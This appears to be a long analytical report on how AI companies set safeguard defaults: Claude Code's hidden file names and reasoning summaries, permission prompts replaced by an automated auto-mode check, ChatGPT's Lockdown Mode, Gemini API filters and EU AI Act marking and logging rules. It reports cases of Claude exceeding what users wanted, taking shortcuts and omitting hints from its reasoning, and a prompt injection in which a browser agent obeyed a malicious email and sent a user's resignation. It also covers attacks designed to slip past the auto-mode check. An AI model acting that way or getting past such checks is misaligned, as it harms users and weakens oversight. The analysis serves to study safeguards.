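Anthropic has encouraged this explanation. In April a spokesperson blamed large companies' slow adoption of Cowork on the missing "governance layer" that their technology chiefs required, according to *Anthropic takes Claude Cowork out of preview and straight into the enterprise*. The spokesperson said, "Today's launch closes that gap." That sales claim was premature. When the transcripts arrived in August, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that the new coverage "closes a gap".

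The way Anthropic distributes the records is better evidence. Anthropic limits them to the plan that large organisations buy, and its training material describes the Compliance API as "expected" for those that handle regulated data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic adds 28 security and compliance integrations for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced connections between the API and 28 products in May. The list has since grown, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* now includes two companies, Hadrius and Global Relay, that offer to archive Claude conversations for firms under American financial regulation. The vendors' own descriptions suggest that they see a market among regulated firms, but don't show that any firm refused to use Cowork without transcripts.

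Some customers didn't wait for the transcripts. Anthropic's *Deploying Claude Cowork across the Enterprise* (2026) advertised an event on 16 April at which PayPal, a payments company, would explain how it was rolling Cowork out. PayPal may have kept the agent away from regulated work, or found the event stream sufficient, but it had started almost four months before the transcripts existed. *Anthropic's own docs say don't use Cowork for regulated workloads* (2026), a legal technology digest from eva, reported in May that legal professionals had become the top user group, well ahead of developers. The digest offers little support for that claim, and legal work isn't always regulated, but the report suggests that the warning hadn't stopped lawyers from using Cowork.

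The timing for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is harder to explain by pressure from regulated buyers. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and added its sessions to the Compliance API about 18 months later, in August 2026, on the same day as sessions from Cowork on users' computers. Businesses had been using Claude Code for much longer than Cowork. Regulated buyers' demands probably do explain why Anthropic built the transcripts and reserved them for Enterprise plans. It may have taken until August because other customers were willing to start using the products without them.

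## What Claude Code shows of its work

Stored records like Cowork's help a company work out afterwards what an agent did, while a live display lets the user stop the agent partway through a mistake. Early in 2026 Anthropic cut back two such displays in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. In August it began replacing most of the agent's requests for permission with an automated check. It published much better evidence for the August change than for the two earlier ones.

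### What a person can watch

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. Claude searches the project for words like "payment", reads the files that look relevant, reasons about the cause, edits some code and runs the tests. If the tests fail, it tries again. Each search, edit or command is a tool call, and a long job can take hundreds.

The programmer has several chances to catch a mistake along the way.

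| Display | What a person might notice | Default before the changes | Default after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the files Claude reads | Claude is looking in the wrong part of the project | Names on screen | A count of files |
| Summary of Claude's reasoning | Claude has misunderstood the task | One key press away | No text |
| Permission prompt | Claude is about to run a harmful command | Claude waits for an answer | An automated check decides |

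The file names on the screen mattered because they were the programmer's main sign of which files Claude Code was reading. It doesn't normally ask before it reads a file, since reading changes nothing. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

### From file names to counts

Version 2.1.20 of Claude Code, from early 2026, replaced file names with summaries such as "Read 3 files". Users objected on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports for the program, and then on the forum Hacker News. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts there as bcherny, gave the company's reasons in February.

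Cherny mainly argued that sessions had become much longer. When Anthropic first released Claude Code, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes days. Users had told the team that the output from these longer sessions was overwhelming. Many programmers use Claude Code in a terminal, a plain text window with little room and only one size of type. Anthropic's staff had tried the shorter display for over a month before release, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it. He accepted that the team had "missed the mark for a subset of our users."

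Those users mostly wanted to catch wrong turns early. One had often seen from the file names that Claude needed more context, and had saved thousands of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, by interrupting to supply it. A chief technology officer reported seeing Claude head for the wrong part of a large codebase at least once a day, because files that mention "payment" can belong to different parts of a business. This person wanted to see the file names in the first three seconds, then start another task while Claude worked.

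Cherny's argument about longer sessions supports both hiding file names and showing them. Nobody will read the name of every file Claude opens over six hours, but a wrong start also wastes more work in a session that long. Showing names for the first minute and counts after that might have satisfied most people.

The counts were hard to defend. Several users asked what use it was to know that Claude had read four files, and one suggested that a spinning icon would do as well. Cherny replied that it was a balance and that the team didn't want to hide everything. The change was worse for blind programmers, whose screen readers speak the text aloud, so they can't glance at a line and skip it. They had to choose between a count with almost no useful information and a fuller display that took far longer to hear.

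Anthropic restored the names through verbose mode, an existing setting for people who wanted more detail. The team reduced that mode to mainly file paths and moved the rest of the detail behind a keyboard shortcut. But the mode kept its old name, so people who remembered it as showing too much text kept rejecting a fix that did roughly what they had asked for. Cherny agreed that "in hindsight, we probably should have renamed it."

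Claude Code also kept the information in logs on users' computers. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, described a program that one frustrated developer built to read these logs and rebuild the list of files and commands as Claude worked. The terminal version of Cursor, a rival coding tool, similarly collapses the output of commands by default. In the forum thread *Option to disable stdout folding in Cursor Agent CLI*, one user planned to quit over this, having caught the agent making many mistakes.

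It is hard to tell whether the shorter display was the right default. Cherny gave no figures for how many users preferred it and didn't explain how the team had measured that. Neither Anthropic's employees, who know the product unusually well, nor the people who join a thread of complaints are typical users.

Ordinary usage counts wouldn't settle it either, because users can read a file name without clicking anything. Suppose a programmer spends five seconds checking the names in each of 100 sessions. In five of them Claude is in the wrong place, and stopping it saves ten minutes each time. The checks take about eight minutes in total and save 50, but a counter would record no use of the display. Anthropic could have learned more from an A/B test that measured how much of Claude's work users threw away.

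### The missing reasoning summaries

Claude usually works through a problem in text before it answers, trying approaches and dropping those that fail. Customers never see this raw reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains that a different model summarizes it and that no setting returns the original.

In February, Claude Code users could still open the summaries with a keyboard shortcut. Then Anthropic stopped requesting them by default. The reference page *Claude Code Configuration* dates this change to about version 2.1.69. By May, users saw only a collapsed line where the reasoning had been, according to *UI & Display*, an unofficial guide to the settings.

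Cherny explained the decision in April, in a reply to a developer who had analysed months of logs and concluded that Claude was thinking less. He wrote that Anthropic had hidden the reasoning "since most people don't look at it" and that omitting the summaries also reduced delay. The change affected only the display, not Claude's reasoning. Anyone who wanted the summaries back could add `showThinkingSummaries: true` to a settings file.

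Anthropic had already made the reasoning harder to see by then. Users had asked in GitHub issue 8477 for a way to keep it always on screen, and the request had 195 reactions when the maker of *Always Show Thinking*, an unofficial patch, wrote about it. Still, low use is better evidence of low demand here than it was for Instagram's encrypted chats, because users could open the reasoning with one shortcut.

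Leaving out the reasoning summaries does reduce delay, but the saving may be small. Anthropic's guide for developers describes the extra delay from summarising as "minimal", but also explains that an answer starts to appear sooner without the reasoning text. Small delays can add up over a session with hundreds of steps. Leaving out the summaries doesn't save customers money, because Anthropic charges for all of the reasoning either way.

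In the same discussion, Cherny said the team puts options that customers are likely to adjust in the main settings. Experimental and "low usage settings" become environment variables, which users generally have to read about before they can find them. This keeps the main list short, but it also makes options with few users likely to stay that way. The team did put the switch for reasoning summaries in the main settings.

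Anthropic has since made the same choice for developers building their own products on Claude. Its recent models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary. Since August it has also been testing a smaller substitute, a short progress note that some models write between tool calls. In Anthropic's example, Claude reports that it has found the cause of an expired login and names the file it is about to edit. Such a note may be more useful to someone supervising an agent than a page of reasoning, because it gives the conclusion and the next step while there is still time to object.

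### How much the reasoning is worth

Reasoning text can leave out what influenced an answer, which is the best reason to doubt that users lost much. In a 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions, confirmed that the models were using them, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned them. It did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1, figures that a commenter quoted in reply to Cherny. Someone who read the reasoning to learn why the model chose an answer would usually have been misled.

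Those models are now old, and the hints were simple enough to use without working anything out. METR, which evaluates AI models, used harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to reason through a hint to use it, the text almost always showed this. A coding agent's work is more like the harder case, since the agent can't plan a change across a dozen files without thinking it through somewhere.

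In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued more broadly that models use written reasoning as working memory on difficult tasks. People or other programs can therefore sometimes read an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. They thought this was valuable but fragile, because new training methods could make the reasoning less readable, and they urged developers to keep it readable.

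Hiding the text from customers doesn't stop that kind of monitoring, because Anthropic still has the full reasoning, but customers can no longer check it themselves. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* reports that the logs on its author's machine still contained the file names that had disappeared from the screen. In place of the reasoning, they had only an encrypted block of about 600 characters, to which Anthropic holds the key.

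Programmers also use the reasoning in ways that don't require it to be a complete explanation. One commenter, reading it, often noticed that the original request had left out an instruction. Another had seen Claude write that it needed to examine several things and then not examine them. A third ran agents unattended, with a program that searched their reasoning for the word "pragmatic", which in their experience meant that Claude was about to take a shortcut. When the word appeared, the program interrupted Claude and told it to do the job properly.

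One user, however, had often seen Claude write confused nonsense in its reasoning and then do the right thing, so stopping it mid-reasoning would have been a mistake. These accounts are all anecdotes, and nobody in the discussion had counted how often an interruption helped.

Cherny read five transcripts from a dissatisfied user and reported that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts from one person can't establish a rule, but they suggest that programmers should be more suspicious of answers that came without reasoning. The collapsed line may be enough to show whether Claude reasoned, if the user knows to look for it.

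The missing text also made it harder for outsiders to investigate the product. Cherny thought the developer's log analysis had probably gone wrong partly because the logs no longer contained the reasoning. But LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that three engineering mistakes did lower Claude Code's quality that spring, for seven weeks before Anthropic explained them, while users blamed themselves. Summaries might not have revealed the cause, but users had less evidence without them.

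Many commenters suspected another motive, which was to prevent distillation. In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on Claude's reasoning to copy some of its abilities cheaply. Anthropic's guide for developers gives this suspicion some support. It states that summaries preserve the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse", and warns that several models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in an answer. Preventing distillation is a good explanation for withholding the raw text, but it doesn't explain why summaries are off by default, because a competitor could turn them on.

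The loss therefore mattered mainly to programmers who read the reasoning and didn't know about the setting. Unease continued after the setting became available. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from workshops in London that May, where some developers felt pushed out of their own work. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, responded that the system was "incredibly secure". OpenAI's customers made a milder complaint. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, users of its coding agent asked for detailed summaries instead of bare headings, and one begged the company not to follow Anthropic.

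### Prompts that people click through

Permission prompts are a stronger safeguard than a display, because Claude can't continue until someone answers. They also cause far more friction, and people who face dozens a day stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

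A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If only two commands in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99.8%. It is more worrying that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about some shell commands, the text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. People evidently do review Claude's proposals when they are asked rarely and about something they care about.

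Anthropic tested the prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed. Using both would have stopped 943, a small improvement for many interruptions.

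The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, since they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Someone changing a company's live database would surely catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But human reviewers could catch four times as many as the testers did and still catch fewer than auto mode.

### How the automated check works

Auto mode lets Claude read files and edit the current project without a check. For most other actions, such as running a command or using the web, it works roughly like this:

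1. A second model looks at what the user asked for and what Claude is about to do. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, so Claude can't talk it into a bad decision.
2. It makes a quick choice between allowing and blocking, and leans towards blocking.
3. If it chooses to block, it considers the same action again, this time reasoning carefully. This rescues many harmless actions.
4. If it still objects, Claude has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

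In an early test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick choice alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But the second look also let more dangerous actions through. Among 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, the full check missed 17%, or about nine. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history.

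Anthropic said auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but acknowledged that it was "arguably a regression" for those who read every command carefully.

Later evidence is mostly favourable, though some of it is weaker than it looks. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

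Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried 720 prompt-injection attacks, and none succeeded in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without any checks, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past auto mode's check. After Anthropic improved the check in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

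### Changing the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the check on 24 March as an opt-in preview. It became the default on individual and Team plans on 14 August. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health privacy law. Users can return to Manual mode with a keyboard shortcut, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole company. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

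This replacement is desirable under the economic model because the new safeguard stops more harm than the old one and causes less friction, which benefits both the company and the public. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although keen users may have been more productive anyway. The company also showed that the old safeguard was failing, but it never showed this for the file names or the reasoning summaries.

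Cursor also removed a blocklist of commands that its agent could not run without asking. Users in *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?* complained that the agent could now delete their files without their approval. Such lists are easy to get around, because there are many ways to write a command that deletes a file.

Anthropic has continued to adjust the remaining prompts. According to release notes from Anthropic (2026), on 30 October Claude Code stopped letting users approve a recently blocked action unless they could read all of it, which should make those approvals more careful. On 9 November, it stopped showing permission prompts for actions by mods (add-ons to Claude Code), even where a user had written a rule requiring Claude to ask. Rules that forbid an action still apply. The November change is harder to defend than the one in August, because users who write a rule requiring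 Claude to ask have chosen to be interrupted.

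## Strict modes in ChatGPT and the Gemini API

A strict mode removes functions or blocks more content to reduce risk. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT for a few kinds of organisation in February 2026 and began offering it to everyone else in June. Google, by contrast, used to turn on adjustable content filters by default in the Gemini API, which developers use to build its models into their own products. Developers now have to turn the filters on themselves.

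### Why prompt injection is hard to train away

ChatGPT's strict mode, Lockdown Mode, defends against prompt injection, the attack in the earlier example of an invoice with hidden instructions. A model receives both the user's request and the material it is working on as text, and has to determine which instructions to follow. An attacker can put instructions into that material, through an email or a web page, and try to pass them off as the user's.

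OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The user's inbox contained a malicious email. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI trains its models to ignore such instructions, but its *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls prompt injection "a hard, open problem". The company expects nobody will ever fully solve it. Techzine reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning and advises organisations to focus on limiting the damage.

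Training makes each attack less likely to succeed, but this helps less against an attacker who can keep trying. If a model resists 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A fixed restriction doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. If the software won't send anything to an outside website, it doesn't matter how persuasive the attacker's text is. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, explains that such a restriction usually does most good when it stops data from being sent out. Data theft of this kind requires access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send the data out. The last is usually the easiest to give up, because an assistant that can't read private files or outside text isn't much use.

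### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode limits the ways data could leave ChatGPT. The details in the table come from OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
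| Deep research, which compiles long reports | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks itself | Off |
| Code made in Canvas, an editing workspace | No access to the network |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download them for analysis, but can work on files the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |

In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, so a careless choice can reopen a route for data to leak. OpenAI advises them to avoid untrusted apps, and not to let even a trusted app write or send anything if an attacker could see the result.

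The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also does not change ChatGPT's memory or the setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations, so it does not work as a general privacy setting.

An attack can still do harm without sending data anywhere. For example, Lockdown Mode wouldn't stop a hidden instruction in an uploaded contract that could lead ChatGPT to summarise it wrongly. Fixed restrictions can also have flaws. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that researchers had found a gap in the mode, which OpenAI then patched. Engineers can at least find and close a gap like that, whereas they can't list every sentence that might fool a model.

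### From executives to free accounts

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) described Lockdown Mode as a setting for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users didn't need it. Only the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers versions of ChatGPT had the mode, and an administrator had to assign it to people.

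On 4 June OpenAI began extending Lockdown Mode to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* (Jungco, 2026) lists the free plan among those eligible. OpenAI had also broadened its description of the mode to include "moments when users are willing to trade" some functions for stricter protection, which could cover uploading a tax return.

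OpenAI had promised the consumer version in February, so this wasn't a concession to critics. The company also didn't limit the mode to its most expensive plans, as Microsoft had done with its email log, probably in part because the mode costs little to provide. It mostly turns features off, including agent mode and deep research, which presumably use a lot of computing power.

Users can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat and leave it on for the rest. Without that option, a person who needed live search once a day might stop using the mode altogether. But people may turn the protection off for exactly the chats in which ChatGPT reads material from strangers.

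OpenAI does not appear to have published usage figures for Lockdown Mode. A single percentage would be hard to interpret anyway, because it would combine people who chose the mode with employees whose administrators chose it for them. It would also count an account as protected even if its owner turned the mode off in half their chats.

Willison liked the design but pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. That's a fair inference, and OpenAI had more or less admitted it two months before the launch. That doesn't mean the mode should be the default, since most people use ChatGPT partly for the functions it removes, and many of their chats contain nothing worth stealing.

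### Elevated Risk labels

On the same day, OpenAI introduced a second safeguard for people who keep the risky functions turned on. It puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex that connect to the network. For instance, a programmer about to give Codex internet access sees the label on the settings screen, with an explanation of what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate.

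This is a good place for a warning because the programmer is making the decision then. A label also disrupts their work less than losing the function would. But it protects people only if they read it and sometimes change their minds. OpenAI also has a reason besides safety to want the label there. According to its *Elevated Risk labels*, the standard warranties for its generally available services don't cover labelled features.

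In the economic model, that could reduce s, the share of the damage that the company pays for. The label gives users information they should have, but the terms that come with it may leave them paying for more of the damage. A company with less to lose from an incident has less reason to spend money preventing one. OpenAI still has a reason to fix the underlying problem, since a warning presumably discourages some customers and the company has promised to remove each label once the risk is low enough. The announcement doesn't give a threshold, so outsiders will have trouble telling whether a label was removed because the feature became safer.

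### Apple's earlier Lockdown Mode

Apple had used the same name almost four years earlier. In July 2022, it announced Lockdown Mode for iPhones, iPads and Macs to defend against the spyware that private companies sell to governments. Apple (2022) described the mode as an "extreme, optional protection" for the "very small number of users" who face such attacks.

At launch, the mode blocked most message attachments other than images. It also blocked wired connections while the iPhone was locked and FaceTime calls from anyone the user hadn't contacted before. It disabled some complex web technologies, including one that speeds up JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. Users could exempt websites they trusted, much as ChatGPT users can exempt a chat.

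Lockdown Mode follows the same reasoning as switching off rarely needed browser functions. Spyware needs a flaw in software it can reach, and the mode blocks access to much of that software. Apple also doubled its rewards for researchers who found ways around the mode, to a maximum of $2 million.

In March 2026 a spokesperson said Apple knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to heise online's *Apple*. This is encouraging, because the mode's users should include many of the people spyware companies' customers most want to watch. But successful spyware hides itself, so Apple may not know about every attack. Some attackers may also have switched to easier devices, which would protect the original target's phone but not the people attacked instead.

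Apple's mode has few intended users and causes a lot of friction, so the economic model would seem to predict its removal. It has survived probably because only the people who turn it on feel the friction. Nobody leaves Apple over an inconvenient setting they have never used, so F is close to zero. R may be larger than the number of users suggests, since the mode supports a claim Apple makes to everyone, that its mobile devices are the most secure on the market.

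Apple also told people from the start to expect low use. Its support page still describes the mode as meant for "the very few individuals" whom sophisticated attackers might target. A company that has said this would find it awkward to cite low use later as a reason to remove the mode. OpenAI's February announcement had the same effect, although the company's broader wording in June weakened that effect slightly.

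### How the Gemini filters work

The Gemini API's filters address a different danger, that of a model producing abusive or dangerous content for users of a developer's product. The filters are separate from the model's training, through which it learns to refuse some requests. They check both the prompt and the answer and can block either one.

Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety measures). The jailbreak category is fairly new, and an older version of the guide had a category for questions about elections instead.

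For each category, the developer chooses how cautious the filter should be.

| Setting | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Off | Nothing |
| Block few | Content with a high probability of being unsafe |
| Block some | Medium or high probability |
| Block most | Low, medium or high probability |

These settings depend on how likely the content is to be unsafe, not how severe it would be. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The filter might rate the first as more likely to be unsafe, though most readers would find the second more violent. The version for Google Cloud customers considers both probability and severity by default, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

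Some protections stay on even when a developer turns off the adjustable filters. Google always blocks content that endangers children, and the Google Cloud version also has a fixed filter for sensitive personal information. The model may still refuse requests by itself.

Even the adjustable filters differ from Lockdown Mode's restrictions. They estimate how likely text is to be harmful, so they can miss harmful text or block a harmless scene in a novel. Lockdown Mode's rule that ChatGPT can't contact a live website doesn't depend on such an estimate.

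### How the default became Off

The Gemini API's safety filters originally blocked anything with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. In September 2024, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced that Google would no longer apply the filters to two updated Gemini 1.5 models unless developers asked for them. Google said this would let developers choose the settings that suited their products.

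That is a weak reason, because developers could already adjust the filters, and the new default affected only those who didn't. Maginative's *Google's New Gemini AI Models are Faster, Cheaper, and More Powerful* attributed the change to developer feedback, which is plausible, but Google's announcement links feedback to shorter answers, not to the filters. At least one developer, Willison, called the new default "a welcome change".

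Google's older guide said that the filters blocked medium-probability content by default, but further down it gave the default for newer stable models as "Block none". A developer who read only the first statement would have thought the filters were on. Google Cloud's page is still inconsistent. It gives Off as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but a list in its instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash marks medium-probability blocking as the default.

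Since Gemini 2.5, the default setting has been Off, which on Google Cloud means developers get no scores from the filter. With "Block none", the filter still scores each answer, and developers can use the scores to apply their own rules, but Google Cloud restricts that setting to some customers. Other developers who want the scores have to accept some blocking.

Google now explains the default by "the model's inherent safety", which is a better argument. Suppose an app handles a million requests a month, of which 1,000 ask for something harmful. If the model refuses 95% of those, 50 harmful answers remain. A filter that catches 80% of them stops 40, but if it also blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests, it makes about 5,000 false blocks, or about 125 for each harmful answer it stops. If a later model refuses 99.5% of the harmful requests, the same filter stops only four harmful answers, and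 the ratio rises to about 1,250 to one.

Whether 1,250 false blocks are too many depends on how their harm compares with the harm the filters prevent. A blocked joke wastes a few seconds of the user's time, while dangerous instructions could get somebody killed. These numbers are invented, and Google's guide gives no real ones. Google may well have measured how much the filters still added for newer models, but it didn't publish that evidence in its guide or its 2024 announcement. Anthropic, by contrast, published test results when it replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts.

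Google's advice to developers has hardly changed. Both versions of the guide describe the default as suitable for most uses and recommend changing it only if an application consistently requires it. Following this advice meant leaving medium-probability blocking on for the early models, and now means leaving all the adjustable filters off.

### What developers complained about

Complaints on Google's developer forum are mostly about blocks that remain after someone has loosened the filters. In *Flash 2-0 doesn't respect BLOCK_NONE on ALL harm categories*, a developer reported that content was still blocked under the loosest setting, and someone who replied acknowledged that something seemed wrong. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations*, RandomGuy wanted help with fiction that used stronger words, and found that some internal safety settings stayed on "no matter what I do".

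These developers had already changed their settings, so the default didn't cause their problem. They may have run into a fault, or one of the protections that Google doesn't let anyone turn off. The posts are better evidence of how irritating false blocks are than of how often they happened. When an answer is blocked, the developer gets an error and has to explain it to a customer, but no error appears when a harmful answer gets through.

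### Do developers change defaults?

The objection to Google's change is that many developers will keep the default without considering the filters carefully. The best-known measurements of this tendency come from outside software. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. All employees were free to join or leave, but participation was 86% among those enrolled automatically and 49% among similar employees who had been hired earlier and had to sign up.

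The effect on developers could be smaller. Most Claude Code users had turned off at least some of its permission prompts, which suggests that developers readily change a default that gets in their way. Google's guides include no comparable figure for the Gemini filters.

These results suggest that developers correct filters that are too strict more often than filters that are too lax. When the filters were on by default and too strict for an app, its developer saw the errors and had a reason to loosen the filters. When the filters are off and an app needs them, the developer may not notice until a customer complains or a journalist calls. On Google Cloud, the Off setting also removes the scores that might have served as an early warning.

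This is a good argument for a cautious default, but not a conclusive one, because a filter that stops almost nothing isn't worth having on, even if people rarely change the setting. A default that scored answers without blocking them would have avoided most false blocks and still given developers some evidence about their own apps. Google had a setting that did this but made Off the default.

### Why the two modes went different ways

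The Gemini filters inconvenienced every developer who kept the default, including those whose customers faced little danger. Developers can switch to another model, and Google was competing for them on price and speed. Lockdown Mode inconveniences only people who turn it on or whose administrators do, so OpenAI could offer it to everyone without making ChatGPT worse for other users.

The companies also presented the changes differently. OpenAI named and announced its mode, and could point to it when a cautious customer asked about data theft. Google listed its new filter defaults among the improvements in an update, after a price cut of more than 50% and answers twice as fast, which made filters look like another thing slowing developers down.

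Lockdown Mode also addresses a weakness that OpenAI has publicly admitted it can't fully fix by training. Google says it turned off the filters because training has made them unnecessary for most uses. Both companies can be right, since they are discussing different dangers. But OpenAI would have much less reason to keep Lockdown Mode if training against prompt injection became reliable. If Gemini's training turned out to be weaker than Google thinks, many apps would have no adjustable filter as a backup.

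The person at risk also has less control in Google's case. Someone worried about confidential files can turn on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT's settings, but a parent whose child uses a homework app built on Gemini can't turn on the API's filters and probably can't find out whether the developer did.

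## Laws that require marks and logs

A legislature can require a company to keep a safeguard on, including one that parents can't turn on themselves, such as the filters in a child's homework app. By late 2026 the European Union, China, South Korea and California had passed laws requiring marks on AI-made content. The EU's AI Act also requires logs for some systems, although the EU postponed those rules in July 2026.

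### What the EU requires for AI-made content

Article 50 of the AI Act gives different duties to providers, which offer AI systems under their own name, and deployers, which use them for professional purposes. Providers must ensure that the audio, images, video and text their systems generate carry a machine-readable mark. Deployers that publish a deepfake, which is AI-made content that people could mistake for the real thing, must tell people that AI made or altered it.

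Suppose an advertising agency uses an image generator to show a film star driving a car she has never driven. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, the generator's developer has to put a machine-readable mark in the picture, and the agency has to add a visible label. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that the agency can't rely on the developer's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to recognise the deepfake without a special tool. If someone makes the same picture for fun and posts it on social media, the developer still has to mark it, but the AI Act doesn't require that person to add a label.

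Small edits are exempt, including removing dust spots and red-eye, which the Commission lists as examples. Meta's platforms had put unwanted "Made with AI" labels on photographers' work for this kind of change. Correcting a text's spelling is also exempt, but summarising a text or replacing a face requires a mark. Source code and an agent's written reasoning don't need one.

Providers must mark the content and also give people who may see it a way to detect the mark. The Commission states that doing only one of these doesn't comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower.

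The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, leaving companies only 13 days to study it before Article 50 took effect. The guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every language, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By 5 November, the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered the text in English and most other official EU languages.

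### Logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider, such as a vendor of applicant-ranking software, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, such as an employer that uses the software.

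Article 12 leaves most of the detail to the provider. It sets specific requirements only for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result.

These rules would not necessarily have filled the early gap in Claude Cowork's records. An agent that summarises invoices isn't high-risk merely because it can act by itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission, agents are not a separate category under the Act, so the logging rules apply only to agents that are high-risk for another reason.

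The logging rules also start much later than planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Label deepfakes, and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Mark output from systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
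| Mark output from older systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Keep logs for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep logs for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

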